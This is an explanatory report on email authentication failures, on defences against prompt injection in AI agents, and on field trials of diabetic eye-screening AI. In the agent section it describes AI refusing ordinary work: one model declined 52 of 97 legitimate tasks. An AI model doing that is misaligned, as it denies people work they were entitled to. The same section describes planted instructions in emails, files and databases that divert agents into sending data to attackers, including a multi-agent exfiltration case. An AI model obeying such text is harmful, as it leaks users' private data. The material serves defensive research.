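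Over a third of the phishing messages in the study came from networks with good reputations, including those of Amazon and Microsoft. Most mail from these networks was legitimate, so blocking them would have stopped a lot of it. Other networks sent mostly phishing but were used only briefly, so a fixed list of them would soon be out of date. Luo and colleagues therefore gave a commercial filter continually updated records of how much phishing each network sent. Over four and a half months, the filter found 3–5% more attacks than the company's existing filters had.

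More recent evidence suggests that most phishing no longer depends on forging a domain. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) examined PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, and found that only 10% forged the sender's address. The other 90% used an address the attacker controlled and imitated someone in the display name or text.

This does not mean that 90% of phishing passes DMARC, because an attacker's domain may have no DMARC record, in which case the message neither passes nor fails. PhishPot is also an open collection and may differ from the phishing that reaches offices. But even if every domain owner adopted the policy `reject` and every server enforced it, most of the messages in PhishPot could still arrive.

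Phishing from hijacked accounts is even harder to block because it passes all three checks. Japan's Council of Anti-Phishing warned about it in 2026, according to the trade publication emailexpert. The council also reported that attackers were still forging Japanese government domains and others that had no DMARC record or the policy `none`. Ordinary forgery therefore remains common enough for stricter policies to be useful.

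Liu and colleagues built a detector for messages that pass authentication under a false identity. It works in three steps:

1. A language model finds the identity that the sender claims, such as "Northbank Payments".
2. The detector looks up the domains that really belong to that organisation and compares them with the sender's domain.
3. If they do not match and the message urges the reader to act, for example by clicking a link, the detector raises an alarm.

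This lets a filter catch some lookalike domains and false display names, which DMARC allows. In tests, the filter caught 86.4% of 14,672 personalised phishing emails written by language models. It caught between 80.5% and 87.1% of real phishing emails from university accounts, spam feeds and decoy mailboxes. It wrongly flagged 0.81% of genuine messages in the main tests, or nearly one a day for someone who receives 100 a day.

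The detector depends on authentication. If a forger could send email from northbank.example itself, the claimed identity would match the domain, and the detector would not flag the message. For the same reason, it does not flag a message from a hijacked email account at the bank.

### Correct messages that failed

Mail servers that check authentication can also reject legitimate mail. Hager and Petrlic investigated this after companies reported that other mail servers were rejecting their correctly authenticated messages for no apparent reason.

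The researchers built their own mail server and sent 109,649 identical messages over four months. The messages came from six domains and went to accounts hosted by Microsoft and Google. Cloudflare and Amazon ran the DNS for the domains, and the researchers signed the messages with DKIM keys of three lengths. Longer keys are harder to break. The table shows how often a Microsoft-hosted recipient reported a temporary error when checking the signature.

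| Key length | Cloudflare DNS | Amazon DNS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 bits | 0.1–0.2% | 8–9% |
| 4,096 bits | 11–13% | 11–13% |

Messages to Google had no such problems. The time of day made no difference either, so busy periods did not explain the errors.

The likely cause is the size of the DNS reply that contains the public key. DNS normally uses UDP, a fast way to send data, and traditionally limited UDP replies to 512 bytes. A server can use an extension called EDNS to announce that it accepts longer replies, or ask again over TCP, which is slower.

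A 2,048-bit key takes up 410 bytes. Cloudflare adds little to that, so its reply fits within the limit. Amazon also lists the DNS servers responsible for the domain, which adds about 140 bytes and brings the total to roughly 550. With a 4,096-bit key, the reply is too long at both companies.

Hager and Petrlic conclude that Microsoft's Exchange Online, a mail service for organisations, has trouble with long replies. The pattern in the table fits this well, but their evidence from inside Microsoft's system is indirect. They found a Microsoft DNS server that does not support EDNS, but that server is used to find where to deliver mail for Microsoft's customers, and the software that looks up senders' keys may be different. Also, if Exchange Online could not handle long replies at all, every such check would have failed, instead of about one in twelve, so something else must affect which checks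 fail.

SPF checks had a similar problem. To find a domain's SPF record, a mail server must fetch all the text records stored under the same name. Large companies often accumulate dozens, because online services ask them to prove they own the domain by publishing a code in a text record. Adobe.com had 69 text records, totalling 5,455 bytes. When the researchers added artificial records to one of their own domains, making its reply larger than 1,232 bytes, the number of temporary SPF errors doubled.

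### When an error leads to a refusal

The 8–9% is the rate of failed signature checks, not of lost mail. DMARC requires only one matching check, so a message that arrives directly from an authorised server can still pass DMARC through SPF even if its signature fails.

Suppose DKIM checks fail 8.5% of the time and SPF checks fail 1% of the time, independently. Both then fail for about one message in 1,200. Forwarding a message through another server usually makes SPF fail, which leaves only DKIM, so about one forwarded message in 12 fails both. For direct mail, the true rate may be higher than one in 1,200, because a DNS problem can affect both checks at once.

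The IETF, which publishes the DMARC standard, says that a message neither passes nor fails if a DNS error prevents the receiving server from completing the check. The server can't apply the domain owner's policy, so it has to handle the message under its own rules. It could defer the message so that the sending server tries again later, which might be enough if the fault is temporary.

According to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, mail from bulk senders must pass both SPF and DKIM, though DMARC requires only one. In a case on Microsoft's support site, Outlook.com refused a lender's mail that passed SPF and DMARC but failed DKIM. Hager and Petrlic tested Microsoft's service for organisations, so their error rates may not apply to its consumer mailboxes. If they do, a bulk sender with a 2,048-bit key and Amazon's DNS could lose a noticeable share of its mail.

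Senders can reduce the errors by using a shorter key, but this also makes the signature easier to forge. Germany's information security agency requires keys of more than 3,000 bits. A newer kind of signature, Ed25519, offers strong security with a much shorter key, but Hager and Petrlic found that neither Microsoft nor Google could verify it, and both rejected the messages. It would be safer for senders to move ownership codes to subdomains, where they do not affect SPF, and for Microsoft to switch all its customers to a newer mail domain that supports EDNS.

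### Forwarded mail and mailing lists

Suppose Daniel gave Northbank his old university address, which forwards mail to his office. The bank's payment notice reaches his office from the university's server, which is not on the bank's SPF list, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature remains valid as long as the university does not change the signed content. This is why the IETF says that a domain with the policy `reject` must sign its mail rather than rely on SPF alone.

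Messages sent through mailing lists often fail both checks. Suppose Elena writes to a list for furniture restorers, and the list adds its name to the subject line and a footer to the text. SPF fails because the message comes from the list's server, and DKIM fails because the text has changed. If Elena's provider has a `reject` policy, some subscribers' mail servers will refuse the message. The list's software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as invalid and remove them from the list.

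The IETF advises domains whose users might post to mailing lists not to publish a `reject` policy, but it concedes that few organisations consider the effect on such mail. List operators have instead adapted their software to replace the author's address in the "From" line, for example with elena=webmail.example@user.restorers.example. The message can then pass authentication as mail from the list, but subscribers no longer see Elena's ordinary address, and their filters have to rely on the list having identified her correctly.

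A system called Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was meant to avoid this workaround. Under ARC, each server that forwards a message records whether the message passed the checks on arrival and signs that record. Daniel's office could then see that the bank's notice was genuine when it reached the university, even if the university altered it afterward.

But a fraudster can also run a forwarding server and sign a false record, so Daniel's mail server needs to know which forwarders to trust. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) reports that ten years of experiments did not produce a reputation system that could identify trustworthy forwarders across the internet. Some mail services kept allowlists of trusted forwarders, which worked between known partners but could not cover the vast, changing set of other forwarders. ARC also did not record what a forwarder had changed,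 so the recipient could not tell a harmless footer from a new bank account number.

Adams and Levine propose that the IETF retire ARC and apply the lessons from it to DKIM2, a planned successor to DKIM that would sign each message's source and destination. Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026), a vendor's guide updated in November, says the retirement has not happened and the working group's chair has proposed waiting for DKIM2. Google still requires ARC records on forwarded and mailing list messages, which it exempts from the rule about matching domains.

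### Small organisations

The FBI advises companies to protect themselves from email fraud by using their own domain instead of free webmail. A small shop that follows this advice has to maintain its own DNS records or pay someone to do it. In a survey by Mailgun, a company that delivers email for businesses, 36.9% of senders did not know about the rules that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024.

Most small senders stay below 5,000 messages a day, but Google permanently classifies a sender as a bulk sender once it reaches that threshold on a single day. Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together. If a shop that usually sent 20 messages a day announced a sale to 5,000 customers with personal Gmail addresses on one day, it would have to meet the bulk rules from then on.

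Using a large mail provider avoids some of the technical work, but the Internet Society notes that it does not guarantee a safe DMARC policy. In the survey it describes, 20.7% of the domains with DMARC records listed no address for receiving summary reports, which can show when genuine mail is failing the checks.

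## Experiments with AI agents behind constrained interfaces

Sender authentication doesn't restrict what a message contains, and this matters more when an AI agent reads the mail. If an email tells Daniel, the bookkeeper in the earlier examples, to forward the company's accounts to a stranger, he will probably ignore it. An agent that manages his inbox receives his instructions and the email's text in the same input, so it may follow the email's instructions instead of his. Anyone who can email him, share a file with him or edit a web page he asks about can add text to that input.

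Prompt injection exploits this openness. The attacker may want the agent to reveal private data, take an action such as making a payment, or give its user a wrong answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also count attacks by users as prompt injection, such as a customer who tries to manipulate a sales chatbot into offering a large discount.

These attacks have often worked on unprotected agents. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Planted instructions diverted the unprotected agents in 15% to 61% of runs, depending on the site and the model. The four models were released by OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, and some newer models resist standard attacks much better.

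### Four designs, from tightest to loosest

The strictest design lets the model only choose from a fixed menu of actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a shop's chatbot that can send customers a link to their last order or point them to the settings for passwords and payments. The model turns the customer's request into a menu choice and never reads the result, so hostile text in an order record can't affect it. But the customer can't ask for anything that isn't on the menu, or anything that requires the model to read a result, such as whether the order will arrive by Friday.

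A looser design gives the agent more tools but makes it choose every step before it reads outside material, as in the earlier example of emailing a schedule to John Doe. The user can't delegate a job whose steps are in that material, such as "do everything on the to-do list in this email", and an agent that searches a database can't decide to search again based on the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little, because other people's messages should seldom determine which actions it takes. A fixed plan can still be dangerous if its tools are broad. For example, if an agent plans only to find and move files, hostile text could still cause it to move sensitive ones to a public folder.

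Another design lets outside material influence the agent's decisions, but only through typed fields, such as dates, numbers or yes/no answers. For example, when screening job applicants, a separate copy of the model reads each résumé and fills in fields such as years of experience and highest degree. The agent then ranks the candidates using only those fields. An applicant can still falsely claim 20 years of experience, but can't use the résumé to instruct the agent to reject everyone else. But the recruiter can't ask about anything that has no field, such as which applicant writes best.

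Typed fields vary greatly in how much they let through. A yes-or-no field has two possible values, so a developer can test the agent's response to both. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a coding assistant that sees outside software only as a formal description, with names of up to 30 characters. Even if those names contain only lower-case letters and underscores, each has about 10⁴³ possible values, too many to test. The programmer also gives up the explanations and examples that normally come with the software.

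The loosest design lets free text through but tracks where it came from. One model reads the text and stores its answer in a labelled variable, and another can pass that variable to a tool without seeing its contents. Ordinary software checks the label before the tool runs. The user can ask for a summary or translation of any message, but the software prevents untrusted text from determining anything sensitive, such as who receives a payment, unless the user approves it.

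### How CaMeL handles an email request

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich combined several of these protections in a system called CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. A planner reads the user's request and decides what to do, while a reader with no tools processes untrusted text.

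*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that CaMeL's designers found in Willison's own proposal. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reader has to find the address, so hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner never receives the address, and the agent follows the steps the user requested but sends the document to the attacker.

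CaMeL adds checks on values like this. Suppose the user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planner sees only this request and a description of the available tools, and it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, such as:

```
message = latest_email()
address = reader("Bob's address", message, format=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow.")
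```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the latest email and labels it untrusted, because an outsider could have written it.
2. It gives the email to the reader, which has to return something in the format of an email address.
3. It labels the address untrusted too, because the address came from an untrusted email.
4. It checks the policy for sending email, which requires a recipient the user trusts. If the address is on the user's approved list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user.

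If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, CaMeL doesn't carry it out, because the program has no such step. If the email causes the model reading it to return a stranger's address, the policy check stops the reminder until the user approves it. But if the model returns another approved person's address, the check passes and the reminder goes to the wrong colleague.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains that each policy is a Python function that the interpreter runs when the program calls a tool. A policy can also depend on who may read a piece of data. Kolluri and colleagues give the usual rules for combining labels. A value is untrusted if anything used to produce it was untrusted, and only people who may read all of its sources may read it:

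readers of summary = readers of notes ∩ readers of contract

If Ann and Bob may read the notes, and Bob and Carol may read the contract, only Bob may receive a summary of both. Checking these permissions doesn't require software to recognise hostile text, so it can support a firmer guarantee than a filter can.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplace, messaging, banking and travel settings, with planted attacks. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an unprotected agent solved 84%.

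CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured this in tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median task.

Later tests showed much larger losses in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. CaMeL succeeded in 18 of 48 runs with its policies on and about twice as many with them off.

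These tests used different models and sometimes adapted software, so their results aren't directly comparable with the original 77%. Results can also depend heavily on setup. CaMeL's planner has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the exact format in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results. CaMeL can reach the original figure with suitable preparation, but a developer who installs it without that work should expect a lower one.

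Garby and colleagues also examined which attacks each part of CaMeL can stop. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs an action that would never appear in the plan, so planning first is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using only planned actions. Even so, with one of the tested models and the policies turned off, CaMeL resisted the attack in 138 of 141 runs of these harder cases. On these attacks, the policies added little security and prevented about half of the useful work. They would probably help more against attacks designed to exploit the plan.

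Planning in advance is much harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. An ordinary agent of this kind looks at the screen again after each action, but a CaMeL planner has to prepare for every screen that might appear. The planner in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) wrote programs that averaged 213 lines and 40 alternative branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo.

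Foerster and colleagues report that this approach kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance and used 1.88 times as many tokens. The 57% comes from a set of 109 tasks that the unprotected agent could solve. The protected agent solved 57% of them at least once in five attempts, but only 28% on the first attempt. A user who can't tell which of the five attempts worked would get much less than 57% of the performance.

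### What the guarantee excludes

CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the agent can take and where labelled data can go, but not whether the data are true. An email can still contain a false date, and the model reading it can summarise it misleadingly. False data can also determine which branch of a program runs. For example, Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked the advertisement because its plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to check, but some attacks passed both checks.

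Some requests require the agent to follow instructions in outside material. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill as instructed in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a fraudulent bill. CaMeL's designers treat this as outside their guarantee. Garby and colleagues built their own agent with data tracking, and this was the only attack that succeeded against it, in two of 1,296 runs. Their agent could have blocked the attack by never acting on the contents of untrusted files, but then it couldn't have paid genuine bills from files.

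Fixing a plan in advance also gives little protection if the plan is too broad. When the user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote its program first, as required, but the program could call any tool named in the file. Instructions planted in the file then worked when CaMeL's policies were off.

The guarantee also assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a planner with a hidden goal. It also requires the tracking software to be correct. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when the secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, even though the unchanged value can reveal the secret just as well.

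Larger gaps can appear when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the records as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. That planner added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

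A trusted agent can pass on hostile content, much as a trusted sender can with authenticated email. Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this problem by dividing each request between agents into two parts. The planner reads the instructions, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output, while the data travel separately in variables that the planner can't read. In tests on five models, the average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and to zero when requests were divided this way.

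Labels on data also don't show whether an action suits the agent's current surroundings. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of an operational design domain to AI agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. In their example, a care-home robot must visit three rooms. Software can check the plan against the home's rules before the robot sets off, but it needs current information to detect that one room is now closed for a medical procedure. They conclude that no single layer of checks can be enough.

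### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues report that strict data-flow policies have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But they argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because researchers count an agent under such a policy as failing when the policy blocks an action, even if a user would have approved it, while they let the unprotected agent do anything without asking. Real products are seldom so permissive. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, can read files on its own in the Visual Studio Code editor but asks for approval before other actions.

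The researchers therefore propose to measure autonomy as well as completed tasks. One measure is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. The other is the share of all tasks that it completes with at most k approvals each:

share at k = tasks completed with k or fewer approvals / all tasks

With k = 0, this is the share of tasks the agent completes on its own. The table shows results for four agents on AgentDojo, all using OpenAI's o3-mini.

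| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Total approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Also tracks data, and asks only when a policy requires it | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from its planner | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the policies | 59.1% | about 17 |

FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system, lets its planner read hidden text when necessary, but reading it restricts what the planner can do afterwards. Prudentia, the researchers' own agent, knows the policies and tries to avoid reading text that would trigger them. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES, but needed about half as many approvals.

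Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. This saves time, but a user who misses a malicious instruction in the email may also authorize a harmful action.

These measures assume that users approve the right actions and reject attacks. Willison doubts that people can do this reliably, because those who get frequent requests learn to approve them without reading. If so, fewer requests could improve security as well as convenience. Researchers would need to test this with real users, since the figures in the table come from simulated approvals.

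The drawbacks of restriction also depend heavily on the task. On the simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, the user only wanted the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, so the agent didn't need to read any post to know what to do. Prudentia resisted every attack there without requiring any approvals. With each of the four models, it also completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent, because hidden instructions no longer distracted it.

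### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has added a simpler set of limits, called Lockdown Mode, to ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting on February 13 for organisations in business, education and healthcare. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal and smaller business accounts. The setting is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

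OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists what the setting disables or limits:

- ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date or missing.
- It may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web, although users can still upload and generate images.
- Deep research, which prepares long reports from many sources, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks, are unavailable.
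- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, and code written in its Canvas editor can't connect to the internet.
- On personal accounts, connected apps lose live access to outside services and the ability to make changes where these conflict with the setting's protections.

In larger organisations, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. The setting doesn't affect internet access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

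Most of these limits restrict the effects of hostile text but don't keep it out. A stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain planted instructions, and OpenAI warns that these may still make ChatGPT's answer wrong. The setting is meant to block the last step of a data theft, in which ChatGPT sends private information to the attacker. It restricts even ordinary browsing because a request to a live website can also send data out.

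Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, explains that an attacker who wants to steal data needs an agent that can access private information, read untrusted text and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. Willison thinks it is easiest to restrict what the agent can send out, because an assistant that couldn't read the user's documents or anyone else's text would be far less useful. These limits also don't depend on an AI system's judgement, which an attacker could manipulate.

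Willison also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. Even with Lockdown Mode on, OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't escape, because it may leak through apps that remain enabled or unforeseen combinations of features. The company gives no figures for how many attacks the setting stops or how many tasks it prevents. Users can turn it off for a single chat, which makes it less inconvenient, but they may be most tempted to do so when a task needs live websites or connected apps.

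### Whether better-trained models need fewer limits

All these designs assume that hostile text may fool a model. The alternative is to train models to ignore such text and then let them use their tools freely. If training worked well enough, users could still give agents all the tasks that a constrained interface rules out. OpenAI now puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that connect to the internet, but it plans to remove each label once security advances have reduced the risk enough.

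Some results from 2026 support this view. Peters-Gill and colleagues made 949 attacks on each of five models in a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL protecting each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
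| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted nearly every attack without help. Flash Lite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so its figure may instead be low because it was unable to carry out many of the attackers' instructions.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) found a similar pattern. Four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's standard attacks in the messaging setting, even with policies turned off. If attackers used only attacks like these, it would be hard to justify an interface that prevented many ordinary tasks.

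But attackers can adapt. Zhou and colleagues note that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for finding attacks, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, the model that resisted all 949 attacks in the other test. By the rule of three, that result suggests a failure rate below about 0.3% on similar attacks, but it puts no limit on the failure rate against an attacker who keeps trying new attacks and reuses whatever works. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise caution against treating the result as evidence of general resistance.

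Zhou and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if an attack did fool the model. Their own system, ELBA, makes agents write programs that must satisfy security policies. The researchers forced the copies of the model that read outside text to follow planted instructions. Between 16% and 42% of 735 attacks succeeded with the policies off, depending on the model. No attacks succeeded with the policies on, but the agent completed the user's task in only 40–48% of runs, down from 67–76%.

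The best argument for keeping limits on agents that handle money or private data is probably that a correctly enforced policy still applies after the model has been fooled. A model's resistance to known attacks is hard to extrapolate to new ones. If an agent only summarises public web pages, a successful attack does much less harm, and a well-trained model may be enough.

Training can also make a model refuse legitimate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it recognised features of a security test. It completed 67 of the 97 without CaMeL, so at least some of the refusals must have come from runs with CaMeL. The researchers suspect such refusals would be less common in real use. Still, a model that refuses suspicious requests itself acts as a gate, and its false refusals reduce coverage as a strict policy does.

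Better models also seem to lose less performance under limits. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, adding CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Foerster and colleagues likewise found that success at computer use depended mainly on the quality of the planner. A stronger planner can plan for more of what the agent might encounter, so having to plan before reading reduces its performance less.

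## Field studies of surroundings rebuilt for machines

Developers can change an AI agent's interface in software, but a machine in a clinic or a warehouse may need someone to provide better lighting, a fence or a trained operator.

### Floridi's account of envelopment

In robotics, a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space it can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi extended the word to any surroundings that people shape to suit a machine. His best-known example is the dishwasher. *AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) compares it with a humanoid robot at a kitchen sink. The robot might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush, or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. A dishwasher needs no such judgement because it works in a closed box and the person who loads it leaves out the tablet.

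In passages from his 2023 book quoted in a Syndicate symposium, Floridi describes envelopment as turning difficult tasks into complex ones. A difficult task takes skill, while a complex one takes many steps or a lot of computation, which machines can supply. He also notes that a program can generate its own practice games of chess because the rules define every possible move, whereas the rules of football only forbid some of the things players might do.

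Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, argued that digital machines succeed largely because people have filled the world with sensors and data, and that the machines themselves have no intelligence at all. His view of what AI could do now looks wrong, since general-purpose models handle letters, questions and computer code that nobody simplified for them. Defending it by calling digital text an envelope would stretch the term to cover almost anything a computer can read. The narrower claim that a given machine fails less often in surroundings shaped to fit it still holds.

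### Robbins's five requirements

Floridi uses envelopment to explain when machines succeed. Robbins uses it to decide when they are acceptable. He argues that people can accept a model whose reasoning they cannot follow if they know five other things about it. For a program that looks for eye disease in photographs, these would be:

- The training data, including whose eyes the photographs show.
- The inputs, such as two photographs of each eye from a particular camera.
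- The function, which is to find patients who need a specialist.
- The possible outputs, such as "disease", "no disease" and "cannot tell".
- The boundaries, meaning the situations the program will meet, such as adults with diabetes at certain clinics.

Weakness in one of these can matter less if another is tightly limited. Robbins points out that a program for the board game Go can only output a legal move, so a strange input does no harm. He also discusses software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He argues that if it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without the software. That holds only if the person answering the call does not become less alert when the software detects nothing.

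Robbins thinks a proper envelope for driverless cars would exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. He also thinks it is unethical to use a machine whose envelope is too hard to build. Waymo's low crash rate is evidence against such a strict rule, because its cars share the streets with all three groups, although the company limits where and when they drive. Robbins accepts that an enveloped machine may be bad at its job, so his five items cannot replace a field test.

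### An American trial with a specified camera

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial tested IDx-DR, a system that gives a result from photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. IDx-DR's maker funded the trial.

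The researchers enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of the disease, and the trial excluded people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. Every practice used the same model of camera. The operators were existing staff who had never photographed eyes before, and they received four hours of training. They followed a fixed procedure:

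1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye.
2. A quality check, itself an AI program, tests within seconds whether they show the right area with adequate focus, colour and exposure.
3. If the photographs fail, the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all.
4. If the third attempt fails, the patient receives eye drops that widen the pupils, and the operator has three more attempts.
5. The system then either reports whether the patient has more than mild disease or refuses to give a result.

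About 65% of patients passed on the first attempt and another 12% on the second or third. The other 24% passed only after eye drops. In the end, the system rejected 33 of the 852 patients with a complete expert assessment, or about 4%. Without the drops, it would have rejected roughly a quarter.

Among the patients it accepted, the system detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease. Another 10 people with that level of disease were among the 33 it refused, so the value of the screening depends partly on what the clinic does with those 33. If it refers them all to an eye doctor, 183 of the 208 people with more than mild disease get a referral, or 88%. If it sends them home, 173 do, or 83%.

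The quality check was also harder to pass for people with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. They needed more attempts and more often needed drops. Their photographs may fail even when the operator follows the procedure correctly.

An almost identical system had detected 97% of cases in an earlier laboratory test, compared with 87% in the trial. Part of the difference is probably because the trial was a harder test. Expert photographers took separate reference images covering more than twice the area of retina that the system analysed, so the reference could include disease outside the system's view. Abràmoff and colleagues also point to the better quality of the experts' images and to the more selective samples of patients in laboratory studies. The fall from 97% to 87% therefore does not measure the effect of the surroundings alone.

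### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google tested its medical AI in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

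*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used the system. The researchers visited 11 clinics regularly over eight months, watching screenings and interviewing nurses. According to the MIT Technology Review article, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

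Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images, and were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in them. The system also had to upload each image over the internet. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in the first two hours.

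NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could take up patients' time and money. A test on stored photographs cannot reveal this kind of refusal because it includes only people who were photographed.

The American refusal rate of 4% is not directly comparable with the Thai rate of more than 20%, because the American rate counts patients after up to six attempts, with eye drops if necessary, while the Thai rate counts images. Without drops, the American rate would have been much closer to the Thai one. The American trial also standardised its equipment, whereas *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven camera models, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels, in images from Thailand's national screening programme in 2015 and 2017.

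The model itself performed well in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients followed at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked the same images. Both correctly ruled out sight-threatening disease in about 95% of cases without it. Even so, 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, were referred because of disease, poor eyesight or an image that the system could not grade.

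The number of patients that screening finds depends on follow-up as well as the model's accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, the gate refuses 21 of them, and the system detects 91% of the other 79, or about 72. If all 21 then see a specialist who recognises the disease, screening finds 93 of the 100. If only half of them go, it finds about 82. In that case, raising the model's detection rate to 97% would add about 5 patients, while getting the other half to the specialist would add about 10. Field researchers can count these missed appointments, which a laboratory test of the model would not include.

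*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing rejected images alongside each patient's medical record, instead of the system automatically referring the patient. This reduced unnecessary travel without requiring a new model, though it took up some of the specialists' scarce time.

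### Where to set the quality threshold

Human readers also reject photographs. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, readers considered from 3% to 27% of images impossible to grade. The paper cites evidence that about half of patients with such images have a significant eye problem. Lowering the image-quality threshold could therefore falsely reassure many of them, and the nurses in Thailand may sometimes have been wrong about the images they wanted the system to accept.

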